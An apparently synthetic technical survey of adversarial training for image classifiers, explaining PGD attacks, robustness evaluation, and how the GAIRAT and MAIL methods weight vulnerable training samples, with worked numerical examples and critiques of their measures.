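# Vulnerable samples in adversarial training: how they are chosen, what the methods miss, and how sample pairs affect robustness

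## Adversarial training and the case for treating samples unequally

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. Someone who knows the inner workings of a neural network can often change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network mislabels it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed such inputs in image classification, according to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Adversarial training generates such images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The original method gives every training image equal weight. Since about 2020, many researchers have argued that images an attacker can easily push into the wrong class should get more weight than images that resist attack.

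A classifier, in this literature, is a function that takes an image (a list of numbers) and returns one score for each class. Researchers call these scores logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$. The loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss over natural samples, which are unaltered images with their correct labels.

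An adversarial counterpart is a natural sample altered to raise the loss while staying within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The distance is usually the largest change to any single color value in the image, and the limit is usually 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so every red, green and blue value can change by up to 8 levels at the same time. A natural sample and its counterpart form a pair.

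### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Over a training set of $n$ samples the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ the loss. The inner maximization is an attack: for each natural sample $x_i$, find the allowed alteration that hurts most. The outer minimization is training, on the images that the attack has found. If the loss stays small for every allowed alteration, then no allowed attack can fool the network on that sample.

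Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice an approximate attack stands in for it. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original back within that limit.

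For example, suppose a two-pixel image has brightness values (120, 60) and the correct label "cat", and a classifier knows only cats and dogs. The dog logit is fixed at 0, and the cat logit is 0.10 times the first pixel, minus 0.02 times the second, minus 10.3. The cat logit for this image is 0.5, so softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.038, +0.008), so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. With $\alpha = 2$, the step changes the image to (118, 62). The cat logit drops to 0.26, the probability drops to 0.56, and the loss rises to 0.57. Both pixels move by the same amount, although the first has five times the effect, because each pixel has its own limit and the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel less than its limit allows.

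Two more steps lead to (114, 66), where the cat logit is −0.22 and the classifier predicts "dog". A fourth step reaches (112, 68), the edge of the allowed region when $\epsilon = 8$. A fifth would overshoot to (110, 70), and the projection would move the point back to (112, 68).

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust this approximation. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

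### How researchers test robustness

A trained network's natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test samples it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. Another attack might succeed where that one fails, so, as Carlini and Wagner point out, testing by attack gives an upper bound on robustness but can't guarantee it.

PGD, usually run for 20 steps in evaluation (PGD-20), tests the network against roughly the same attack it was trained on. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, maximizes $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, which is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Papers on adversarial training commonly run PGD steps on this loss and still call the result CW. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial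 Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), tests whether a sample survives four different attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, one searches for the smallest alteration that changes the predicted label, and one works without gradients.

Croce and Hein found that PGD alone can overestimate a network's robustness. When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow even if a successful alteration lies nearby. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but two. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percent.

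Most experiments use small images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has the same number in 100 classes, and SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The usual networks are ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, and the larger WideResNets, which are named for their depth and width. WideResNet-34-10, for example, has 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

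On the public leaderboard RobustBench, as of April 2026, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% and 44.04%. The best entry reaches 93.68% and 73.71%, with the help of 300 million synthetic training images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the 98 models on this CIFAR-10 track and got much lower figures, 87.49% natural and 53.44% robust accuracy. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One entry scores 75.28% under it but 73.10% under an attack better suited to its design, and so ranks second.

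### Hard samples before adversarial training

The idea that some training samples matter more than others is much older than these attacks. In a support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) depends only on the training points nearest to it, which are called support vectors. Boosting algorithms such as AdaBoost train classifiers in sequence and give more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

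Object detection supplied the closest model for what came later. A detector may check 10,000 to 100,000 locations in one image, of which only a few contain an object. Each empty location adds very little loss, but together they can swamp the rest. Engineers had long dealt with this by picking out hard examples for training. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every example and changed the loss instead, to

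$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\gamma$ a setting, for which 2 worked best. At $p = 0.9$ the extra factor is 0.01, so an easy example counts a hundredth of what it did before. At $p = 0.5$ the reduction is only fourfold. Lin and colleagues noted that statisticians' "robust" losses do the reverse: they shrink the influence of examples with large errors, on the suspicion that these are outliers. Mining hard samples therefore rests on an assumption that the hard samples are informative, and not mislabeled or hopeless.

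### The argument for explicit weights

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied this thinking to adversarial training in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They call natural samples near the decision boundary "attackable" and those far from it "guarded". Their method, GAIRAT, multiplies the loss on each natural sample's adversarial counterpart by a weight. The weight is larger when the natural sample withstands fewer PGD steps. They do not consider outliers, and they also give large weights to misclassified natural samples.

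Their case begins with capacity, the range of functions that a network can fit. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 easily fit all the natural training images of CIFAR-10, but when Zhang and colleagues trained networks on adversarial versions of those images, the error on them hardly reached zero even after 100 epochs (passes through the training set). Adding many more parameters helped only a little, and a larger $\epsilon$ increased the error. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, even the error on natural training images hardly reached zero. Mądry and colleagues had already seen something similar in networks with too little capacity, which failed to learn under PGD training and predicted one class for every input. Zhang and colleagues concluded that capacity is scarce in adversarial training, and that a network should use it on the samples that shape the boundary.

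Scarce capacity is an interpretation of the measured training errors, and part of the support for it is loose reasoning. The argument is that the neighborhood to be smoothed around each image grows exponentially with the number of pixel values $d$, as $(1+\epsilon)^d$. But the allowed region around an image is a cube of side $2\epsilon$, whose volume $(2\epsilon)^d$ shrinks as $d$ grows. Volume alone also does not determine how complicated a function must be to stay constant over the region.

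*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also provides direct evidence against the strong version of the claim. Dong and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. They then replaced the true labels with random ones, which require a far more complex decision boundary. Standard adversarial training failed to converge, but TRADES, a variant that also trains on the natural samples, still reached nearly 100%, so the network had enough capacity. Dong and colleagues traced the failure of the standard method to unstable gradients. When they began with the loss on natural samples and phased in the adversarial loss, training on random labels converged. The limit that Zhang and colleagues measured is therefore best read as applying to particular networks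 within 100 epochs, and it may be due as much to optimization as to capacity.

Zhang and colleagues tracked how many PGD steps each of the 50,000 training images withstood during standard adversarial training. The number rose as training went on and jumped at epoch 30, when they cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). Guarded samples thus come to outnumber attackable ones. Object detection has a similar imbalance, but there it comes from the data, whereas here it emerges as the network improves. Zhang and colleagues measured the increase in guarded samples, but their claim that these samples then "overwhelm" the network and cause robust overfitting, the late fall in robust accuracy on test samples, is a hypothesis. GAIRAT reduced that fall under PGD attacks, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations, since reweighting samples also changes much else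 about training.

Guarded samples may still be important to robustness, though later work often assumes they are not. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* describes samples far from the boundary as less important, and *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) argues that altering confidently classified samples adds little robustness for the computation it takes. But *Robust Alignment* (2026) varied the strength of the attack separately for samples near the boundary and for all others, and found that weakening it for the others significantly reduced robustness. This does not refute GAIRAT, which gives guarded samples a smaller weight rather than a weaker attack, but it suggests that guarded samples stay guarded partly because the network keeps training on their adversarial counterparts.

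Cross-entropy loss already gives hard samples more influence. The gradient on a sample's correct logit has magnitude $1 - p_y$, so it is seventy times as large for a sample with a correct-class probability of 0.30 as for one at 0.99. Zhang and colleagues argue that additional weights are still needed because of what they call the "blocking effect". A network trained on the worst alterations that an attack can find learns to stop them from producing large losses. The size of the loss then becomes a poor guide to which samples matter, so the training procedure needs another measure, such as the number of steps an attack needs to succeed.

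This is the least tested part of the case. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the losses of attackable and guarded samples, or show that they overlap more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found much smaller losses after PGD training than after ordinary training, as the blocking effect would predict, but they plotted only a handful of images and did not check whether the loss still ranked samples correctly. Some of the ranking must survive, because a counterpart that the network misclassifies has a correct-class probability of at most one half, and so a loss of at least 0.69. With ten classes, though, a correctly classified counterpart can have a loss as high as 2.30, so the loss alone cannot tell the two apart between 0.69 and 2.30. How many samples fall within that range would have to be measured.

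The premise that hard samples need more attention nonetheless became widely accepted. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes a consensus that networks don't learn hard adversarial samples well enough, though its title contradicts this view.

### Two problems with the weighted methods

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Delving Deeper Into Vulnerable Samples in Adversarial Training*, accept that vulnerable samples deserve special treatment but identify two problems with existing methods. First, the methods ignore connections among different pairs of natural and adversarial samples. Each term in a weighted sum of losses concerns one such pair and, apart from the scaling of the weights, doesn't depend on where any other pair lies, even one from the class that the attack is pushing toward. Second, the rule for selecting vulnerable samples misses some that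 the model easily misclassifies after a small alteration, so these get no extra weight.

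## Measuring vulnerability and turning it into a weight

To select vulnerable samples, a training method needs a number for how vulnerable each sample is. The obvious choice is the sample's distance from the decision boundary, meaning the size of the smallest alteration $\delta$ that changes the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

$$d(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_\infty : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

An attacker with limit $\epsilon$ can change the prediction exactly when $d(x) \le \epsilon$. Computing this distance exactly is intractable for deep networks (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, 2024), and attacks that search for the smallest alteration are slow. Weighted methods therefore use faster substitutes, which they recompute throughout training because the boundary keeps moving. GAIRAT counts the steps a PGD attack takes to change the prediction. *Probabilistic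 Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposed MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), which uses the network's predicted probabilities instead.

### The step count

GAIRAT takes its step count from the same PGD attack that makes the training counterparts. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the image where the attack starts and $x^{(t)}$ the image after $t$ steps. Before each of the $K$ steps, the algorithm in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* checks whether the network still classifies the current image correctly, and adds one to the count if it does:

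$$\kappa(x,y) = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x^{(t)}) = y\big]$$

$K$ is usually 10. In the two-pixel example above, the classifier predicts "cat" for the starting image and for the images after steps one and two, then "dog" from step three on, so the count is 3. A sample that the network misclassifies at the start and at every later step has a count of 0. The attack runs all ten steps even after the prediction changes, because training uses the last image as the counterpart.

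Zhang and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as the least number of steps that PGD needs to fool the network, but their algorithm counts every correctly classified image along the way, which can give a different number. Suppose an attack crosses the decision boundary at step 3, crosses back at step 4 and stays across from step 5 on. The least number of steps is 3, but the algorithm returns 4. It also never checks the image after the last step, so in a 10-step attack a count of 10 covers both samples that are first misclassified at the tenth step and samples that are still classified correctly after it.

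The count requires almost no extra computation. PGD already runs the network at every step to get a gradient, so the only added work is comparing two labels.

The step count is a crude measure of distance. Zhang and colleagues approximate the distance as $\kappa \times \alpha$, the count times the step size. For the two-pixel image that gives 3 × 2 = 6 brightness levels, while the true distance is 0.5/0.12, or about 4.2. Rounding up to a whole number of steps does little harm, but a larger problem begins after the fourth step. With a step size of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, an attack that starts at the natural image and keeps its direction reaches the limit in four steps, and after that no pixel value can move farther from its original. Ten steps would correspond to a distance of 20/255, two and a half times what the attack allows. A sample first misclassified at step 8 may therefore be no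 farther from the boundary than one first misclassified at step 5, because the attack may only have needed more steps to find the right combination of changes.

The count also depends on where the attack starts. In many of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues started it at a random point within the limit, not at the natural image. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) call the count unstable because a different start can change it for the same image.

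Ten steps are enough to sort most of the samples that PGD can successfully attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD needed a median of three steps against an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. Most successful attacks on robust networks also took few steps compared with the number allowed, though some images took thousands.

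The case for GAIRAT also depends on the step count providing information that the loss does not. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, offers some evidence of this from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. Durgule adversarially trained one small network with a limit of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and another with a limit of 0.2. Average losses along a 20-step attack were similar for the two networks, but many more of the second network's step counts were at the last step. Durgule concludes that the counts reflect robustness better, because the networks' robust accuracies were 8% and 68% against attacks with a limit of 0.2. However, the reported losses and counts come from attacks with a limit of 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 73% and 75%, so similar losses would be expected. The experiment also compares whole networks, whereas GAIRAT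 needs a measure that ranks samples within one network.

### Objections to the step count

Wang and colleagues object that the count takes few values. With $K = 10$ there are only eleven, so samples of quite different vulnerability get the same count. They also object that the count is "path-dependent", because two attacks could start at the same natural sample and end at the same counterpart but give different counts if they crossed the boundary at different steps.

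Wang and colleagues illustrate the second objection with a single image. Under a 50-step PGD attack, the loss almost stopped rising at the 14th step, and the network still classified the image correctly at the end, so its count was 50. A modified attack, which carries over part of each step into the next and searches for the best step size, fooled the network at the 15th step. A high count can therefore result from a weak attack rather than a robust prediction. This is a serious flaw, but it isn't path dependence as they define it, because the two attacks ended at different counterparts. Any measure that relies on PGD to find the counterpart has the same flaw.

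Wang and colleagues also compare the count with one of their own measures, the natural margin defined below. Samples with counts of 7 and 9 had similar typical margins, and margins varied widely among samples with the same count. They take this as a sign that the count is unstable. It could equally be a sign that the margin is unstable, because both measures are substitutes for the true distance, and a disagreement between them doesn't show which is closer to it.

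### Three probability margins

A probability margin is the predicted probability of the true class minus that of the likeliest wrong class:

$$\mathrm{PM}(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)$$

It lies between −1 and 1. A positive margin means that the prediction is correct, a negative one that it is wrong, and zero that the image is exactly on the boundary. Wang and colleagues define three measures based on this idea, where $T$ is the total number of attack steps:

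$$\mathrm{PM}^{\text{nat}} = \mathrm{PM}(x), \qquad \mathrm{PM}^{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{PM}(x^{(T)}), \qquad \mathrm{PM}^{\text{dif}} = p_y(x) - p_y(x^{(\kappa)})$$

The natural margin is computed on the natural sample, and the adversarial margin on its final adversarial version. The difference margin is the drop in the true class's probability from the natural sample to the image at step $\kappa$, the first step at which the prediction is wrong. For all three margins, a smaller value is supposed to mean a more vulnerable sample.

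For the two-pixel image, the probability of "cat" starts at 0.62, falls to 0.45 at the third step, and ends at 0.39 at the edge of the allowed region. The natural margin is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, the adversarial margin is 0.39 − 0.61 = −0.22, and the difference margin is 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17.

The adversarial margin needs no extra computation, because training already runs the network on each sample's adversarial counterpart. The natural margin needs one extra run per sample, unless the training loss already includes natural samples, as in TRADES. The difference margin needs that run too, plus a probability that PGD has already computed.

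The natural margin does not measure how a sample responds to an attack. Two samples with a margin of 0.6 get the same score even if a single attack step makes the network misclassify one of them. The adversarial margin omits the network's prediction before the attack, so a value of −0.9 can belong to a sample that the network first classified confidently and correctly, or to one that it already had wrong. Fakorede and colleagues criticize the adversarial margin for this, and base their weights on the network's confidence in the natural sample and on how far the attack changes its prediction.

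The adversarial margin can also be misleading when an attack gets stuck. If PGD stalls on the correct side of the boundary, the margin stays positive and the sample looks safe, just as it does when its step count is 10. The margin is path-independent only in that any two routes to the same counterpart give the same value, and a different attack may produce a different counterpart. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured vulnerability separately under PGD and CW attacks and found that the 10,000 most vulnerable CIFAR-10 training images were not the same under both.

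The difference margin has worse problems. Its definition contains the step count, so it depends directly on the path, although Wang and colleagues call it path-independent. It also makes the safest samples look vulnerable. If ten steps of PGD lower the probability of the true class only from 0.99 to 0.97, the attack has barely moved the prediction, yet the difference margin is 0.02. That is close to the lowest possible value, so the sample would count as one of the most vulnerable. Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments without this measure because they considered its geometric meaning very similar to the natural margin's. This is roughly true for samples that PGD defeats, but not for samples that survive.

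Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well one such margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, tracks the true distance to the boundary. They estimated this distance for each CIFAR test image with an attack that searches for the smallest successful alteration. They then ranked the images by margin and by estimated distance, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair of samples and 0 when they agree on half. It was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, and between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13 CIFAR-100 networks. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues scored 0.75, which means the rankings agreed on about seven pairs in eight.

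The other two CIFAR-10 networks scored only 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods designed to directly enlarge the distance to the boundary, which suggests that the link can weaken when training targets that distance. None of the 32 networks was trained with GAIRAT or MAIL, so the link may or may not hold under reweighting.

The result also doesn't automatically carry over from logits to probabilities, because the same logit margin can correspond to different probability margins. Suppose there are ten classes, and the true class has a logit of 2 and the runner-up a logit of 0, giving a logit margin of 2. The probability margin is 0.76 if the other eight logits are very low, but 0.39 if they are also 0. Wang and colleagues prefer probabilities because logits can have different scales in different classes. In their comparison, switching to logit margins lowered accuracy under AutoAttack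 from 50.6% to 49.2%.

### GAIRAT's weight function

GAIRAT turns the step count into a weight with

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The weight therefore falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the count increases. The setting $\lambda$ shifts the curve sideways: for $K = 10$, the weight is exactly one half at a count of $5 + \lambda$. Zhang and colleagues used $\lambda = -1$ in several experiments, but $\lambda = 0$ in their main comparison on a WideResNet.

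| Step count | Weight, $\lambda = -1$ | Weight, $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.00005 |

With $\lambda = -1$, nearly all of the change in weight happens between counts of 2 and 6. A sample that the attack defeats immediately gets about 160,000 times the weight of one with a count of 10, so the function nearly drops the most resistant samples from training. Gao and colleagues found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2.

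Zhang and colleagues leave the best choice of function open. They also tried a straight line, $1 - \kappa/(K+1)$, which still gives a count of 10 a weight of 0.09, and an S-shaped function based on the sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The $\tanh$ version gave the highest robust accuracy under PGD-20. Since $(1 + \tanh u)/2 = \sigma(2u)$, it is the sigmoid version with twice the slope, so the experiment mainly tested how sharply the weight should fall, and a sharper fall worked better against PGD. Lowering $\lambda$, which moves weight away from resistant samples, also raised robust accuracy under PGD, but with a larger drop in natural accuracy.

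### MAIL's weight function

MAIL uses the sigmoid too:

$$w = \sigma\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta)\big)$$

Here the bias $\beta$ is the margin at which the weight is one half, and the slope $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. Wang and colleagues mostly use the adversarial margin, which they found slightly better than the natural one. MAIL-AT applies the weights to standard adversarial training with a slope of 10 and a bias of −0.5, the same settings as in their published code. MAIL-TRADES uses a slope of 2 and a bias of 0, and applies the weights only to the part of the TRADES loss that compares the predictions on a natural sample and its adversarial counterpart.

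| Adversarial margin | Weight in MAIL-AT | Weight in MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| −0.1 | 0.018 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | 0.14 |

The weights in MAIL-AT fit poorly with the method's motivation. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that data closer to the decision boundary are more critical and deserve larger weights. Yet a counterpart exactly on the boundary gets a weight of 0.0067, while one far on the wrong side, at −0.9, gets 0.98, or about 147 times as much. The cross-entropy loss widens the gap because it already produces larger gradients for hard samples. Its gradient on the correct logit has a magnitude of at least 0.95 for the distant counterpart and as little as 0.5 for the one on the boundary. Together, the two effects can give the distant counterpart almost 280 times as much influence.

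This was deliberate, because Wang and colleagues consider samples in the "wrong-prediction area" the most critical, since the attack has succeeded on them. A very negative adversarial margin may also indicate that the natural sample was close to the boundary, which leaves the attack more room to go past it. If an attack lowered every sample's margin by the same amount, ranking by adversarial margin would give the same order as ranking by natural margin. In practice the amount varies from sample to sample, and a mislabeled image is also likely to have a very negative margin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MAIL may give mislabeled images abnormally large weights and so train the network to fit errors.

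A weight based strictly on closeness would peak at the boundary. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* uses one of this kind to choose which samples to attack:

$$w = \frac{1}{|\text{logit margin}| + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A sample with a logit margin of −0.1 gets the same weight as one at 0.1, and both get nearly ten times as much as a sample at 1 or −1. GAIRAT's function does neither. It gives every sample with a count of 0 the same weight, whether the natural sample is just over the boundary or far beyond it.

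MAIL's experiments also cast some doubt on the objection that the step count takes too few values. When Wang and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in MAIL-TRADES with a function that has only two weights, 0.8 and 0.2, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.3%, compared with 50.6% with the sigmoid. Each figure varied by about 0.2 points between training runs. If two levels work almost as well as a continuous scale, having only eleven is unlikely to be GAIRAT's main weakness.

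### Normalization and burn-in

Networks train on small groups of images called mini-batches, and update their parameters after each one. Both methods rescale the weights within a mini-batch of $m$ images so that they average 1:

$$\omega_i = \frac{m \, w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j}$$

After this step, only the ratios between weights matter. A mini-batch of resistant samples would otherwise produce almost no update. If every counterpart in a mini-batch lay exactly on the boundary, MAIL-AT would first give each a weight of 0.0067, which this step would raise to 1.

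For a mini-batch of four samples with step counts of 0, 3, 5 and 10, GAIRAT's weights with $\lambda = -1$ become 2.00, 1.76, 0.24 and 0.00001. A sample's final weight depends on which other images are in its mini-batch. In an extreme case, if one sample with a count of 4 shared a mini-batch with 127 samples that have a count of 10, its weight would rise from 0.5 to almost 128, and almost all of the update would come from that one image.

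MAIL-AT is also sensitive to small differences in margin. For margins above about −0.2, its weight function is nearly exponential, and the bias cancels out when the weights are rescaled. In this range, a sample whose margin is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, even when the network classifies both adversarial counterparts correctly.

Both methods begin with a burn-in period in which all weights are 1, so training is identical to the unweighted version. Zhang and colleagues explain that distances from the boundary carry little information before the classifier has learned much. Their burn-in lasted 30 of 100 epochs for a ResNet-18, 60 of 120 for a WideResNet, and 75 of 100 for a version based on TRADES. MAIL's lasted 74 epochs. In all these cases reweighting starts around the first cut in the learning rate, so it affects only the later phase of training, when each update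 is small.

Zhang and colleagues found that, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a shorter burn-in improved robust accuracy under PGD more, with a small loss of natural accuracy, while a longer one improved it only slightly but left natural accuracy unchanged. If early weights were mostly noise, the shorter burn-in should have made the network less robust. The burn-in thus also controls how much reweighting the network receives in total, so two weighted methods are hard to compare if their burn-in periods differ.

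### Three samples in two different orders

The two measures can disagree about which samples matter most. Imagine three photographs, each under a ten-step PGD attack:

- A cat, which the network narrowly mistakes for a dog before any alteration. After ten steps its probabilities are 0.30 for "cat" and 0.60 for "dog".
- A truck, which the network classifies correctly until the third step. It ends at 0.10 for "truck" and 0.85 for "automobile".
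- A ship, which the network classifies correctly until the sixth step. It ends at 0.18 for "ship" and 0.78 for "airplane".

Treating the three as a mini-batch and rescaling the weights to average 1 gives:

| Photograph | Step count | GAIRAT weight ($\lambda = -1$) | Adversarial margin | MAIL-AT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1.58 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Truck | 3 | 1.39 | −0.75 | 1.56 |
| Ship | 6 | 0.03 | −0.60 | 1.24 |

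GAIRAT gives the cat the largest weight and the ship almost none, while MAIL-AT gives the ship six times the weight of the cat. They differ because GAIRAT uses the step count, which depends on when the attack crosses the boundary, and MAIL-AT uses the adversarial margin, which depends on where the attack ends.

The cat starts on the wrong side of the boundary, so its count is 0, but the predicted probabilities change slowly near it and ten attack steps don't take it far. The ship starts well inside the correct region, but the probabilities shift quickly once the attack finds an effective direction. GAIRAT's order, which puts the cat first, makes sense if a sample's importance depends on its closeness to the boundary, while MAIL's makes more sense if the size of the error an attacker can cause is more important.

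The ship's low weight in GAIRAT also depends partly on the path the attack took. Its step count is twice the truck's, but both attacks crossed the boundary within 8/255 of the original image, and the ship is not necessarily twice as far from the boundary. An attack that moved in the right direction sooner might have crossed at the third step and still ended at the same counterpart. The ship's GAIRAT weight before rescaling would then have been 0.88 instead of 0.018, while its MAIL-AT weight would have stayed the same.

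## Vulnerable samples that the methods overlook

GAIRAT gives the ship image a weight of only 0.018 before rescaling, even though a PGD attack fools the network on it after six steps. GAIRAT also overlooks samples on which PGD fails but a better attack would succeed. Other samples may be vulnerable mainly to attacks not used in training.

### Samples at the maximum step count

A sample that barely survives a ten-step attack gets the same count, 10, as one that the attack hardly affects. Wang and colleagues plotted the counts of CIFAR-10 images and found what they call critical samples among those at 10. They considered the proportion low, but argued that ignoring these samples in training makes a network easier to fool with a CW attack.

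GAIRAT gives these images almost no weight. With $\lambda = -1$, 50,000 of them, the size of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, would have a combined weight of 0.31, less than the 0.50 of a single image with a count of 4.

One vulnerable sample that the methods overlook is an image on which PGD stalled at step 14 but a modified attack succeeded at step 15. At each of the first 15 steps, the modified attack tried step sizes from 4/255 to 6/255, larger than the 2/255 that Wang and colleagues use in training. It kept the size that raised the loss most and added 80% of the previous step's movement. Wang and colleagues did not use this attack to count steps, because a count means little when the steps differ in length.

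Test accuracies give a rough idea of how often PGD misses vulnerable samples. Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, and it classified 51.16% of test images correctly under PGD and 48.57% under AutoAttack. At least 2.59% of the images therefore withstood PGD but not AutoAttack. For a network trained with GAIRAT, the gap between the two accuracies was 23.7 points. These figures suggest that PGD misses few vulnerable samples when GAIRAT's reweighting begins and many more by the end, although GAIRAT computes its weights on training images, not test images.

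MAIL's adversarial margin has no such ceiling, so it distinguishes samples that narrowly survive an attack from safe ones. In MAIL-AT, an adversarial counterpart with a margin of 0.05 gets about 4,900 times the weight of one with a margin of 0.9. But its weight is still only 0.004, compared with 0.98 for a counterpart with a margin of −0.9, so samples that narrowly survive have little influence in MAIL-AT too.

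High step counts can also be misleading when they are below the maximum. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) compares step counts with distances from the decision boundary for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and finds that samples at similar distances needed different numbers of steps. This was true both under PGD and under DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly moves toward the nearest boundary as estimated from the gradients. It concludes that distance alone doesn't capture vulnerability, because a sample that takes more steps is harder to attack. But an attacker limited only by $\epsilon$ can take as many steps as needed, so a sample's vulnerability to that attacker depends on its distance.

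### Weights close to zero

Gao and colleagues found that GAIRAT gives about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images weights below 0.2. With $\lambda = -1$ and before rescaling, these weights correspond to a count of 5 or more. A count from 5 to 9 means that PGD found a misclassified image within the allowed distance, so the sample is vulnerable by GAIRAT's own test but still gets little weight.

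Suppose, as a simplification, that one-fifth of the images shared all the weight equally. Only about 26 of the 128 images in a mini-batch would then affect the network, each with five times its usual influence. Any error in measuring their vulnerability would therefore matter more.

Wang and colleagues tested an even harsher rule by replacing the sigmoid in MAIL-TRADES with a hinge function, which is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 43.4% under AutoAttack, but only from 53.7% to 52.2% under PGD. They blame the samples with zero weight, although MAIL-TRADES still trained on the unaltered versions of them.

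It is unclear which samples the hinge function dropped. The printed formula, $\max(0, \gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta))$, gives zero weight to the smallest margins and so drops the most vulnerable samples. MAIL is meant to do the opposite, so the formula may contain a sign error. If it does, the hinge function dropped the safest samples, and those samples mattered more for training than the argument for reweighting implies. Either way, testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the damage.

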